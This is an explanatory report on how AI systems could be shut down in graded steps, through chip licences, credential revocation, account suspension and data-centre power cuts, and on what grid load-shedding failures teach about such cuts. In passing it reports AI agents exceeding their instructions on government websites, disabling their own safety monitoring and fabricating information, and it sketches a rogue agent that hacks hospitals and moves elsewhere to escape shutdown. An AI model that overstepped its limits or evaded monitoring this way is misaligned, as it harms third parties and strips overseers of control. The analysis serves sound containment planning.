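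Chips could also be designed to stop working unless someone regularly permits them to run. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips with an "operating license" that would not work without valid authorisation. Axios reports that versions of this technology exist but that, according to the think tank, they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to the chips would also have to coordinate to ensure that every cutting-edge chip had the mechanism. Chips already in use without it would presumably keep running.

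Such a licence doesn't depend on a stop command getting through. Whoever controls a rogue data centre could block a command, but the chips' authorisation would still run out. The drawback is that a chip can't distinguish a refused renewal from a failed signal, so it stops in either case.

Suppose each licence lasts 24 hours and every chip renews its licence hourly. If the issuer stops renewing licences to halt a dangerous system, the chips running it will continue for another 23 to 24 hours. Every licensed chip, including those in hospitals and banks, would have the same 23 to 24 hours before stopping if the issuer's computers broke down. A one-hour licence, renewed every minute, would stop the dangerous system within an hour, but an hour's breakdown at the issuer would then shut down every customer in the scheme.

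If its own systems are working, the issuer can avoid part of this dilemma by renewing every licence except those of the suspect chips. A second, independent issuer would make accidental stops rarer, since a chip could get its renewal from either. But both would then have to refuse before a dangerous system stopped, the same trade-off grid engineers face with paired relays. Because each licence covers a whole chip, even a perfect scheme could not cut off one customer without cutting off any other customer on the same chip.

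None of these cuts reaches every copy of a model. O'Brien and colleagues exclude openly released models from their framework for that reason, although the owner of the chips running a copy can still stop that copy. Feldgoise and colleagues write that stopping an agent that has left its intended environment may require different owners to make several broad cuts at once.

### What companies have done in real incidents

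Popchanovska and colleagues have made the largest count so far of responses to AI incidents. They took 9,705 entries from three public databases, with one news article per entry, and used a language model to extract what companies, courts and regulators reportedly did afterwards. The model found responses in about 70% of the articles, and the researchers sorted the responses in 6,893 articles into 32 types. Depending on the database, 19.5% to 25.2% of these articles report a restriction or withdrawal of the system, 33.5% to 44.6% report legal or regulatory action, and 30.1% to 42.8% report an investigation.

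Restrictions and withdrawals appear in only about 14% to 18% of all entries when articles that reported no response are included, though some of those articles didn't describe an AI incident at all. The true frequency could be higher, because newspapers cover lawsuits and fines more readily than an engineer switching off a feature, and people outside the company are less likely to hear about narrower cuts. Popchanovska and colleagues also caution that a reported action may never have happened or may not have worked.

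The study's main limitation for graded shutdown is that its "System and Feature Restrictions" category covers both disabling one feature and taking a whole model offline. The study can therefore show that cutting back a system is an ordinary response to trouble, but not how often companies managed a narrow cut or whether they tried one before a broad one.

In July 2026, OpenAI stopped using a new model internally after safety failures that its earlier tests had missed. OpenAI writes that it rebuilt the safeguards to assess whole sequences of actions, and by 22 July it had restored limited access, according to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*. The cut was reversible in the full sense because the model came back in stages and under closer monitoring.

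The Hugging Face incident went less well. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Afterwards OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's largest planned runs were still on hold in August, while smaller ones continued. In September OpenAI paused training of its latest models within hours of disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Those incidents dated from the summer, so the pause was a slow response to the events.

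That same month OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). All four stops affected training, internal use or an unreleased model, so customers lost nothing they were already using. The stops are evidence that a developer will halt work it fully controls, but they are little evidence of how it would cut off part of a live service that other businesses need.

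OpenAI has since set a 30-minute deadline for narrow cuts. If its monitoring flags an agent and responders can't establish in that time that the alarm is false, the flagged process stops, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Axios reports that the company wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures" for severe cases. O'Brien and colleagues propose automatic restrictions where a system can fail faster than people can react, and human judgement for other restrictions.

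### What a narrow cut requires

To stop one agent, an operator must be able to tell its actions apart from everyone else's. The simplest way is to give every agent its own identity and credentials. Companies often find it easier to let several programs share a key, but then the logs don't show which program made a payment, and revoking the key stops all of them.

The operator also needs an inventory of every credential the agent can use, who issued it and who can revoke it. A list of the keys the company issued may be incomplete. In one incident Condon describes, OpenAI's agents found developer keys for US Department of Education data, although they gathered only public information. The inventory should also include permissions that nobody deliberately chose. A Meta employee was alarmed when the company's Muse agent reminded her to answer a message on the encrypted messaging service Signal.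 A colleague then discovered that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones, according to Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026).

Cutting off one customer contains a fault only if the service keeps customers' accounts separate. Other Meta employees told colleagues that Muse had sent them bank balances that were not theirs and a childcare request they had not made, and they feared it was mixing up accounts. Muse had also made up information about purchases, so it may have invented some of these details rather than leaked them from other accounts. If it was mixing up accounts, closing the one where the trouble appeared might not fix the cause, and Meta would have to stop the shared part of the service for everyone.

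The operator has to keep records of each agent's actions where the agent can't tamper with them. OpenAI disclosed in October that some of its agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A separate system that accepts new entries but doesn't let the agent change old ones would preserve the evidence, which the operator needs to decide where to cut and to check that the cut worked.

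O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers reserve the right in their customer contracts to restrict or withdraw a model. Otherwise an operator might hesitate for fear of breaching a contract while the damage continues.

### One faulty agent, cut at three levels

Suppose the insurer has an agent that pays small claims, another that drafts letters, and 200 clerks who use the same model to read documents. The developer has 5,000 other customers on that model. The payment agent begins paying some claims twice. It makes 30 duplicate payments an hour, averaging $400 each, so the insurer loses $12,000 an hour.

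| Where the cut falls | Who makes it | Who loses service |
|---|---|---|
| The payment agent's credentials | The insurer's administrator | Policyholders with small claims, until staff take over the payments |
| The insurer's account | The developer or the cloud seller | The same policyholders, the letter-writing agent and all 200 clerks |
| The model for all users | The developer | All of the above and 5,000 other customers |

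With separate credentials and a good inventory, the administrator might find and disable the right key in ten minutes. The insurer would lose about $2,000 and nobody else would notice. Without an inventory, the search might take three hours and cost $36,000 in wrong payments.

In that case the insurer would do better to have its whole account suspended while it searches. If the suspension took effect after 20 minutes, the wrong payments would come to $4,000. The clerks would then be without the model for two hours and 40 minutes, a combined 533 hours of work or so. Even if they could do nothing useful in that time, this would cost about $21,300 at $40 an hour, bringing the total to roughly $25,300. Suspending the account is therefore cheaper than a slow narrow cut, but more than twelve times as expensive as a fast one.

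Stopping the model for everyone would save the insurer no more money if the fault lay in its own agent. But if an update to the model had caused the double payments, agents at other insurers might be making the same mistake, and suspending one account would leave them running. The developer would then need to roll back the update, and it would have to compare records from several customers to know that the update was the cause.

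## Cutting the electricity to a data centre

Cutting off a data centre's electricity is the best-known proposal for stopping an AI system whose developer cannot or will not stop it. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could do this quickly within the law. If private companies refused to act, the realistic option would be to go to court, and cutting grid power would be a weak fallback at best.

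The white paper covers American sites that run a model for users, whether the model's developer or another company operates them. Running a model takes far less computing than training one, so these sites are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than training sites. Colgan and colleagues are concerned with loss of control, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous system. They set aside misuse and ordinary breakdowns because officials can still order an owner to act in those cases.

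### The last of six steps

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder and put electricity last, as the least precise and most costly.

| Step | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | The developer or the company deploying the model | The system conceals its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2 | Disconnect the system or revoke its credentials voluntarily | The developer or cloud company | The agent has accounts or credentials that nobody knows about |
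| 3 | Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shut down the site | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Compel others to disconnect the site from the network | Network carriers, internet exchanges and the owner of the building | One missed connection is enough to defeat it, and the legal powers are ill-suited, untested or both |
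| 6 | Cut the grid supply | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers abroad |

The steps run roughly from the most cooperative to the most coercive, not from the narrowest to the broadest. Step 3 can take a model away from every customer in the world, while step 6, applied to one building, affects only the companies with servers there. An operator planning a graded shutdown therefore could not simply follow the steps in order.

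A power cut becomes relevant only when the earlier steps have failed. Colgan and colleagues describe four ways they could fail. The developer may be unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons, or it may be unable to. Its own credentials and monitoring may have been turned against it. Or the people in charge may not agree in time that they have lost control. The white paper warns against treating these as unrelated accidents, since a capable system might cause all four.

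### When officials might want a power cut

Officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in a civilisational emergency, so Colgan and colleagues base their case on a scenario in which a moderately dangerous system is running on hardware that officials can identify.

In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model for private use and trains it further for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the resulting agent on rented capacity in a colocation data centre, a building where several companies keep their servers. Over several weeks the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and starts extracting payments presented as consulting fees. The firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The original developer can't help, because its licence gives it no control over the modified agent or the machines.

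The operator of the building could still switch off the rented servers. If it refused, a court could order it to, but the agent would go on extracting payments while the court acted. The scenario also assumes that the agent stays on those servers. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that cutting the power is unlikely to work on a system that can re-establish itself elsewhere before anyone detects it and issues an order. A power cut is therefore useful only against a system that is dangerous enough to justify one and can't move before it happens. Nobody knows how many real incidents would fit that description.

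The white paper identifies five ways a shutdown order could fail, including trouble physically locating the agent, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainty. The agent may be hard to locate even if the developer is honest, because failover can move its work between sites within seconds.

Colgan and colleagues also criticise current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act, for example, relies on developers keeping control of their systems, but in the middle-range scenario the developer has already licensed that control away.

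### What happens when the supply fails

Data centres are built to survive a power cut. occamedge's *Dark Gigawatts* lists the responses in order of speed. Capacitors in the newest server cabinets react within milliseconds. Uninterruptible power supplies, which are battery banks with control electronics, take over in under a second. The batteries usually need to last only minutes, until diesel generators can power the whole site. The servers should keep running throughout, and a customer would probably not notice.

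After that, the site can run as long as it has fuel. Suppose the insurer's faulty payment agent, which was losing $12,000 an hour, runs in a building with 48 hours of diesel. If the utility opens its breaker at noon on Monday, the agent keeps paying until noon on Wednesday and loses another $576,000. A fuel delivery on Tuesday would prolong the losses, so officials would also have to stop the tankers.

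Stopping the servers at once requires disconnecting the batteries and shutting down the generators as well as cutting the grid supply. The batteries and generators are on the operator's premises. A willing operator could more easily turn off only the servers that need to stop. If the operator is unwilling, officials need to get inside, probably with a court order, and once inside they can disconnect the power without the utility. Cutting the grid supply therefore adds little in either case, except as pressure on an operator whose fuel is running out.

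Some sites will have no grid supply to cut. *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026) describes two gas-powered, off-grid data centres under development in West Texas. Amazon's would have a capacity of 7.6 gigawatts and Microsoft's, a joint project with Chevron, about 2 gigawatts. To cut off either one, officials would have to stop its power plant or the gas that feeds the plant, and the data centre's owner or its business partners are likely to control both.

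In a colocation data centre, a utility can usually disconnect the building but not one tenant's room. If the whole building has good backup power, everyone keeps running, including the target. If tenants have different amounts of backup, those with the least will stop first. A hospital's records system might fail on Monday afternoon while a well-funded cyber firm on the next floor runs until Wednesday.

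American officials have already used emergency powers to take data centres off the grid, but they did so to save electricity. During a winter storm that left more than a million people without power, Energy Secretary Chris Wright authorised the grid operators PJM and ERCOT and the utility Duke Energy to tell data centres to start their backup generators, according to Luke and Harrison. PJM serves much of the mid-Atlantic region and ERCOT most of Texas. In July 2026 the Energy Department told East Coast data centres to do the same during a heatwave, to leave more power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). In both cases the data centres were meant to keep working, so the same order would not stop a dangerous AI system.

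### What a sudden loss of demand does to the grid

An accident in Northern Virginia tested these backup systems on a large scale. The region's "Data Center Alley", a 30-square-mile area outside Washington, has more than 200 data centres and uses about as much electricity as Boston, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Big Tech's data center boom poses new risk to US grid operators* (2025). On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230,000-volt line and caused a permanent short circuit, according to Power Magazine. The line's protection worked correctly, but 60 of the data centres still switched to their own generators at once, removing about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid.

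Automatic reclosing is part of the explanation. When a fault is permanent, each attempt to reclose the line causes another dip in voltage. Many data centres count these dips, riding through the first few and switching to backup power if they continue. NERC (2025) calls this a "3 strikes you're out" approach. It is sensible for one building, because unstable voltage can damage the electronics. But when many buildings have similar settings, they all switch at the same time, much as the zone 3 relays acted together in 2003.

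NERC's *Incident Review* warns operators and planners to expect such losses even when the grid clears a fault normally. Planners have long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power station, but not for a loss of demand this large. Modern Power Systems explains in its summary of the review that when demand vanishes, the frequency rises, and the voltage also rises because less power is flowing through the lines. Generators automatically reduce their output, but one already at its minimum can't go lower. To bring the voltage back down, operators also switch off capacitor banks, which normally support it.

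A similar loss followed in February 2025, and a much larger one on 22 July 2026. At 7:56 that morning, a mechanical failure took a 230,000-volt line in Northern Virginia out of service. According to PJM, data centres using 2,970 megawatts switched to backup power. This raised the voltage, which caused a second group, using 1,099 megawatts, to leave the grid too. Total demand on PJM's system fell from 99,984 megawatts to 96,205. Operators cut generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, where NERC allows 30, and the grid had no significant reliability problems.

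The events in Virginia are strong evidence that losing grid power doesn't stop a data centre. Colgan and colleagues likewise cite two recent events in which on-site power kept data centres running after their grid connection was severed. The Virginia events are more mixed as evidence that a deliberate cut would endanger the grid. The Stargate site in Abilene, at about 600 megawatts, is less than a sixth of the load that PJM lost and recovered from in July. Operators of a grid the size of PJM's could probably disconnect one such site safely, especially with a few minutes' notice to reduce generation in step. If nobody knew which site was running the dangerous system and operators cut off a dozen at once, the risk would be greater. The second wave in July also suggests that a sudden cut to one group of data centres could cause neighbouring ones to disconnect.

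Regulators are still writing the rules. NERC issued recommendations in September 2025, after disturbances in which the losses of demand "were not predicted through the current planning studies". The responses led it to issue a more serious alert on 4 May 2026, with seven "Essential Actions" on how utilities model, test, connect and operate large computing sites. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) describes reductions and oscillations that develop within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond. But the Essential Actions are not binding, and utilities face no penalties for ignoring them, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026).

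In July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale electricity sales, ordered NERC to submit by the end of the year the first enforceable standards for computing sites. PJM expects rules in 2027 on how much disturbance a data centre must tolerate before it disconnects from the grid. Those rules should make accidental losses rarer, but they won't make a deliberate cut more effective, because data centres will still have batteries and generators.

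### Turning the power down

A data centre can also use less electricity while staying connected, by slowing or pausing some of its work. In Phoenix in 2025, engineers tested software that did this in response to signals from the grid. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (2025) reports that the software, which needed no new hardware, cut the power use of a 256-GPU cluster by 25% for three hours during peak demand while keeping the work within agreed limits on performance.

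*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026), by engineers from the software company Emerald AI, the Electric Power Research Institute, National Grid, NVIDIA and Oracle, describes a later trial on a 130-kilowatt cluster. The system combined grid signals, measurements of the cluster's power use, and control over the order in which jobs ran. It could reduce the cluster's load rapidly, or hold it down for a sustained period, without degrading service for high-priority jobs.

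Suppose a cluster uses 100 kilowatts: 50 for a live chat service, 30 for training a model and 20 for summarising documents overnight. The grid operator asks for a 25% reduction. The software pauses the summaries, which saves 20 kilowatts, then slows the training enough to save another five. People using the chat service notice nothing. When the request ends, the software returns both jobs to full speed.

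The trials are good evidence that a cooperative operator can reduce its load job by job, which is far more precise than anything a utility can do from outside. But the trials were small. Abilene's estimated capacity is about 4,600 times that of the 130-kilowatt cluster, and a site that size may have many tenants who disagree about whose work can wait.

Containment would also require a different rule for choosing which jobs to pause. The software in the trials protects urgent work and pauses work that can wait, so a dangerous agent running through the live chat service would keep its full share of power. To contain it, the operator would have to tell the software which job was suspect. The 130-kilowatt trial team also showed that it could move work to clusters in regions where the grid was under less strain. This helps a grid operator, but a misbehaving agent moved from Virginia to Oregon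 could still do harm.

This method would not work if the operator refused to help or somebody else had taken over its systems. The software that slows the jobs runs inside the operator's own data centre and follows the operator's instructions, so an outside authority can send a request but can't make the software comply. The method could still help a site prepare, because one that can already identify, measure and pause individual jobs to save electricity has much of the equipment it would need to stop a job for safety.

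### Rules for cutting large customers first

Texas has made such reductions compulsory for some customers. In 2021, Winter Storm Uri left millions of residents without power or heat while industrial sites stayed online. When officials later forecast that demand on the state's grid could double in six years, legislators drafted a law that allows data centres to be cut off in emergencies. Phil King, a state senator who co-wrote it, told The Spokesman-Review that more than 200 Texans died in the storm because they lost power. The law, Senate Bill 6 of 2025, covers sites that use more than 75 megawatts and does not compensate them for the interruption, according to Compute Law Blog. Large customers can separately volunteer to reduce their use in return for payment.

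PJM tried to go further in January 2026, when it announced that new large customers who did not bring their own power supply would have to reduce their use early in a shortage (PJM, 2026). The version it filed with FERC on 13 August covered new sites of 50 megawatts or more, starting in June 2027. The American Public Power Association explains that as supplies approached dangerously low levels, PJM would notify utilities to "reduce or transfer" these customers' demand before anyone cut off households. PJM presented the plan as a way to connect data centres quickly without making power less reliable for everyone else.

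FERC rejected most of PJM's plan on 9 October. It found that the plan intruded on the states' jurisdiction and might be discriminatory, according to *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026). Most of the affected data centres buy their electricity at retail, which the states regulate. *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* (Gayed, 2026) quotes FERC's objection that the plan would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed".

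FERC has been more receptive to interruptions that customers accept in advance. The National Law Review describes separate rules that let a data centre built beside a power plant connect before the necessary grid upgrades are finished if it agrees to reduce its electricity use ahead of an emergency. FERC required PJM to offer services of this kind and largely upheld that decision in 2026. By November, PJM had turned to a proposal to study new power plants and new large customers in a single one-year review, while other grid operators emphasised flexible demand more (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

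The Texas law and PJM's plan were written for electricity shortages. A data centre that switches to its own generators does all the grid needs, so PJM's wording allows a "transfer" as an alternative to a reduction. Neither scheme gives officials grounds to disconnect a site because of what its computers are doing. The legal dispute is still relevant to AI because it shows that a grid operator can have the technical means to reduce customers' supply but lack the authority to choose which customers. FERC took eight weeks to rule on PJM's plan and mostly rejected it.

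FERC did accept one part of the plan that could help in an AI emergency, a registry of large customers. Under the outline in PJM (2026), each entry gives a site's location, grid connection points and power use. Officials who already knew which building they wanted to disconnect could use the registry to find the utility and lines that supply it. It would not show which models were running inside, and it leaves out every site below 50 megawatts, a threshold nearly 400 times the size of the 130-kilowatt cluster.

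## How grids shed load in stages, and how the schemes have failed

A grid that loses more generation than its reserves can replace has to cut off some customers. Engineers set the size and order of these cuts, known as load shedding, long in advance, and operators reconnect everyone afterwards. Relays shed load automatically, within a second or so, when the grid's frequency falls too far, and control-room staff do it by hand when a shortage is likely to last for hours or days. Official inquiries have examined how these schemes performed in Britain in 2019, Texas in 2021, India in 2012, and Spain and Portugal in 2025.

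### How fast the frequency falls

When a large power station trips, the other generators can't raise their output instantly. For the first moments the missing power comes from the energy stored in their heavy spinning rotors. The rotors slow down as they give up this energy, and the frequency falls with them. Engineers describe the stored energy by an inertia constant, the number of seconds for which it could supply the system at full rated output. The frequency then falls at this rate, in hertz per second:

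(lost power × nominal frequency) ÷ (2 × inertia constant × system size)

The 2 appears because a rotor's energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so a rotor that slows by 1% loses about 2% of its energy.

If a 50-hertz grid with a size of 50 gigawatts and an inertia constant of 4 seconds loses 5 gigawatts of generation, its frequency falls by (5 × 50) ÷ (2 × 4 × 50) = 0.625 hertz a second. Britain starts shedding load at 48.8 hertz, which is 1.2 hertz below normal. This grid would reach that level in about two seconds.

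Less inertia leaves even less time to shed load. Solar panels and most wind turbines connect to the grid through electronics and contribute little or no inertia. *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) gives an inertia estimate of 2.19 to 2.69 seconds for Spain and Portugal at the time of their 2025 blackout. At 2.4 seconds, the same loss would lower the frequency by just over 1 hertz a second, so it would reach 48.8 hertz in about 1.2 seconds.

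The frequency on a real grid usually falls more slowly than the formula predicts, because the formula leaves out the reserves that start adding power as soon as the frequency drops. Even so, control room operators would have only a few seconds, which is too little time to choose which customers to cut off. Engineers therefore put relays in substations and set each one to disconnect its feeders at a chosen frequency. The frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, so the relays can act in the right order without exchanging messages.

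### Nine stages

Britain's Grid Code, the rulebook for companies that use the transmission network, sets nine stages for England and Wales.

| Frequency (hertz) | Share of demand cut at this stage | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 48.80 | 5% | 5% |
| 48.75 | 5% | 10% |
| 48.70 | 10% | 20% |
| 48.60 | 7.5% | 27.5% |
| 48.50 | 7.5% | 35% |
| 48.40 | 7.5% | 42.5% |
| 48.20 | 7.5% | 50% |
| 48.00 | 5% | 55% |
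| 47.80 | 5% | 60% |

Because load is shed in stages, nobody has to estimate the size of the shortage during the emergency. If cutting 5% of demand stops the frequency from falling, the other 95% keeps its supply. If the frequency keeps falling, more relays disconnect customers until supply and demand balance or the scheme has no customers left to cut.

The stages can still overshoot. Suppose relays and breakers together take 0.2 seconds to disconnect a feeder. On the 50-gigawatt grid above, the frequency falls another 0.125 hertz in that time, to 48.675, so it passes the thresholds at 48.75 and 48.70 before the cut triggered at 48.80 takes effect. If demand is also 50 gigawatts, the three stages disconnect 10 gigawatts to make up for a loss of 5, which turns the shortage into a surplus.

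To limit this, engineers can space the thresholds further apart, but then a large shortage does more damage before the scheme sheds enough load to match it. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) mentions that some grids, particularly on small islands, also measure how fast the frequency is falling, so that a steep fall triggers the cuts earlier.

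A developer who restricts an AI model in steps would face the same problem on a longer timescale. If a restriction takes an hour to show any effect on the harm, a developer who waits only ten minutes before imposing the next one will cut off far more customers than necessary.

### Rotating cuts

Automatic shedding can stop a collapse, but it can't make up for power stations that stay out of service for days. In a long shortage, the grid operator orders each local utility to cut its load by a set number of megawatts. The utility disconnects one group of feeders, reconnects them after an hour or so, and moves on to the next group. If the rotation works, no household is without power long enough for the house to freeze or the food to spoil.

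Utilities exempt feeders that supply critical loads, such as hospitals, from rotating outages. They also try to keep feeders with automatic frequency relays out of the rotation, because a feeder that is already off can't provide relief in a sudden emergency.

Suppose a utility has 100 feeders of equal size. It exempts 30 and reserves another 25 for the automatic relays, which leaves 45 to take turns being cut off. If the grid operator orders a 15% cut, each of the 45 is off for one hour in three. A 30% cut raises that to two hours in three, and at 45% all of them are off all the time. Each additional exemption makes the outages longer for the remaining feeders.

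### Britain, August 2019

On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line north of London. Small generators on local networks, producing about 500 megawatts, then disconnected. The Hornsea offshore wind farm reduced its output by 737 megawatts, and the Little Barford gas power station lost 641 megawatts. These figures come from *National Grid Power Outage Report Published*, a summary of the grid operator's findings by the consultancy TNEI.

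These losses were larger than the reserve the grid operator had scheduled, though the reserve was almost enough. The frequency was recovering and had reached 49.2 hertz when another turbine at Little Barford tripped, removing a further 210 megawatts, according to Modern Power Systems. All the backup power was already in use, so the frequency fell to 48.8 hertz. This triggered the relays for the first stage of shedding, and local network companies disconnected 931 megawatts of demand.

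The scheme did what its designers intended. According to the rail regulator, ORR, the frequency stayed below 49 hertz for only about 33 seconds and was back to normal less than four minutes later. None of the other eight stages had to operate. Ofgem, the energy regulator, held the generators that had failed to stay connected mainly responsible. The companies behind Hornsea and Little Barford agreed to pay £4.5 million each, according to Ofgem's *Companies pay £10.5 million over 9 August power cut*. According to FH Publishing, perhaps 17% of the reserve in certain categories did not deliver, and if it had, the relays might not have needed to cut anyone off.

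For the public, the worst disruption was on the railways. The UK Energy Research Centre's *What happened on August 9th* explains that two types of train in south-east England had power converters that shut down within a fifth of a second when the grid frequency fell to 49.0 hertz. On some of these trains, the equipment then locked and the driver could not restart it. Those trains stood on key routes for hours until technicians arrived with laptops. Most other trains ran through the same disturbance without notable trouble.

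The trains' own settings, not the shedding relays, stopped them at 49.0 hertz, before the frequency fell to the threshold for shedding, so better shedding would not have kept them running. Rail planners could have found the conflict beforehand by comparing the frequency at which the trains shut down with the frequency at which the grid begins shedding load.

About 1.1 million customers lost power. The official review found that the essential services affected included a few hospitals, an airport, a water treatment works, a chemical works and some railway power and signalling supplies. In some cases, including the trains, the service's own protective equipment responded. FH Publishing asks whether engineers could at least have put the first stage on feeders that supply no essential services. That seems achievable for the first stage, which covers 5% of demand, but much harder for all nine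 stages, which cover 60%.

Anyone who plans a staged shutdown therefore has to know what depends on each switch, including how customers' equipment reacts when the supply worsens but doesn't stop. If an AI developer slows a model down because that seems gentler than withdrawing it, a customer's program that expects an answer within five seconds may treat the model as unavailable and lock up until an engineer resets it. The developer may not know that the program exists.

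### Texas, February 2021

In the week of 14 February 2021, Winter Storm Uri disabled power stations across Texas. For more than two days, an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation was out of service, according to the federal inquiry, FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021). That was nearly half of the state grid's record winter demand at the time. The grid operator, ERCOT, ordered utilities to cut 20,000 megawatts. Smaller cuts on neighbouring grids brought the total to 23,418 megawatts, the largest deliberate disconnection of customers in US history.

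The cuts achieved their main purpose of keeping the Texas grid from collapsing, but the outages did not rotate among customers as they should have. If a cut of 20,000 megawatts had been spread evenly over the record winter demand of 69,871 megawatts, each customer would have lost power for about seven hours a day. Instead, some of the more than 4.5 million people who lost power went without it for as long as four days, according to American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*.

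Exemptions were part of the reason the outages did not rotate. Utilities kept critical feeders on, along with many that they needed for automatic load shedding. ERCOT ordered such large cuts that utilities in some areas had to turn off most or all of their remaining feeders, which left few or none to rotate with. Households on the same feeder as a hospital kept their power throughout, while others a few streets away were left in the freezing cold without it.

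Yet the exemptions did not cover some of the equipment the grid needed. Much of the electricity in Texas comes from natural gas, and many gas wells and processing sites run on electricity from the grid. NBC DFW reports that gas shortages were the second leading cause of power station outages in the storm, and that the forced power cuts helped shut down some gas well operators. The cuts therefore worsened the power shortage they were supposed to relieve.

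Such a loop can make a shortage worse. Suppose every 100 megawatts of cuts stops enough gas to disable 20 megawatts of generation. The operator then has to cut another 20 megawatts, which disables 4 more, and so on. The cuts total 100 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 125 megawatts, a quarter more than the original shortage. If every 100 megawatts of cuts disabled 50, the total would be 200 megawatts. The real ratio in Texas probably varied by district, and frozen equipment stopped many wells whether or not they had power. The inquiry still recommended further steps to keep gas suppliers connected during forced cuts.

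Utilities have to revise their exempt lists regularly, adding whatever the recovery depends on and removing customers that no longer need protection. Without removals, the list grows until too few customers are left to share the rotating cuts. Which AI uses to exempt is a large question, but the tools used by the people handling the emergency are an obvious candidate. If the engineers tracing a misbehaving agent read their logs with the same model the agent runs on, withdrawing that model from everyone will slow their search.

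### India, July 2012

At 2:33 a.m. on 30 July 2012, India's northern grid collapsed while supplying about 36,000 megawatts. At 1 p.m. the next day it collapsed again, along with the eastern and north-eastern grids, and the Ministry of Power Enquiry Committee put the affected load at about 48,000 megawatts. Only a few pockets kept their supply on either day. There had been a near miss on 29 July, according to the state auditor's report, CAG (2014).

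The northern region had been importing large amounts of power. When the lines carrying it tripped, demand there far exceeded generation, which is the emergency that frequency relays are meant to handle. India had one set of relays that operated when the frequency fell below a fixed threshold and another that operated when it fell too fast. By design, they should have disconnected thousands of megawatts of demand.

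Much of that relief did not arrive. The *Record of Proceedings* of the country's Central Electricity Regulatory Commission (CERC) reports that the northern grid's control centre complained about this, blamed the region's utilities for breaking the grid code, and pointed out that the Enquiry Committee had found the relays' response inadequate. Another CERC record quotes the committee's recommendation that the state transmission companies "immediately enable" both kinds of load shedding. The wording suggests that some of the relays were not in service.

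Officials had known about the gap for more than two years. During a disturbance on 2 January 2010, relays with a fixed frequency threshold shed about 128 of the 1,140 megawatts they should have, and relays that responded to how fast the frequency was falling shed about 297 of 2,420. A representative of the control centre gave these figures to the regulator, and they appear in the record of *In re Grid Disturbance*. Together, the two sets of relays shed about 12% of the planned load.

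Incentives may explain some of this. A state that sheds load cuts off its own customers, while every state on the grid benefits. If its neighbours' relays work, a state can leave its own switched off and lose nothing. If every state reasons this way, the planned load shedding won't happen. Companies that share responsibility for containing an AI system could face a similar problem, with each keeping its own customers connected in the hope that another company will disconnect theirs.

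The problem continued after the 2012 blackouts. On 15 May 2023, shedding in eastern India again fell short when the frequency dropped below 49.4 hertz. In response, the region's power committee asked for relays to be tested twice a year at larger substations and once a year at smaller ones, with random inspections as well (ERPC, 2024). EPRI describes a worldwide trend over the past five years of schemes disconnecting less load than expected in major events.

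Rooftop solar is one reason load shedding can fail. Suppose a feeder's customers use 10 megawatts and their panels produce 2 on a winter morning. Disconnecting the feeder then relieves the grid of 8 megawatts. At noon in June the panels may produce 13 megawatts, so the feeder sends 3 megawatts to the grid, and disconnecting it makes the shortage worse. A relay that measures only frequency will disconnect the feeder in both cases. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the European inquiry into the 2025 blackout, describes a remedy called reverse-power blocking, which prevents a relay from disconnecting a feeder while power is flowing out of it.

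EPRI also reports that many grid operators used to check the available relief once a year or less, and mainly for hours of peak demand. Some now display it in the control room in real time, which is much better because the relief depends on what customers are doing at that moment.

For an AI service, the equivalent would be to make the cut in a drill and count what is still running. Revoking a set of keys might not stop all of an agent's traffic, because cached keys, automatic retries and credentials missing from the inventory could each keep part of it going. The developer won't know how much continues without measuring it.

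### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed completely. Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of load and Portugal 5,900, according to Digital Substation. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, appointed a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to investigate. In its final report, published in March 2026, the panel called this the first blackout in Europe to begin with voltage that was too high.

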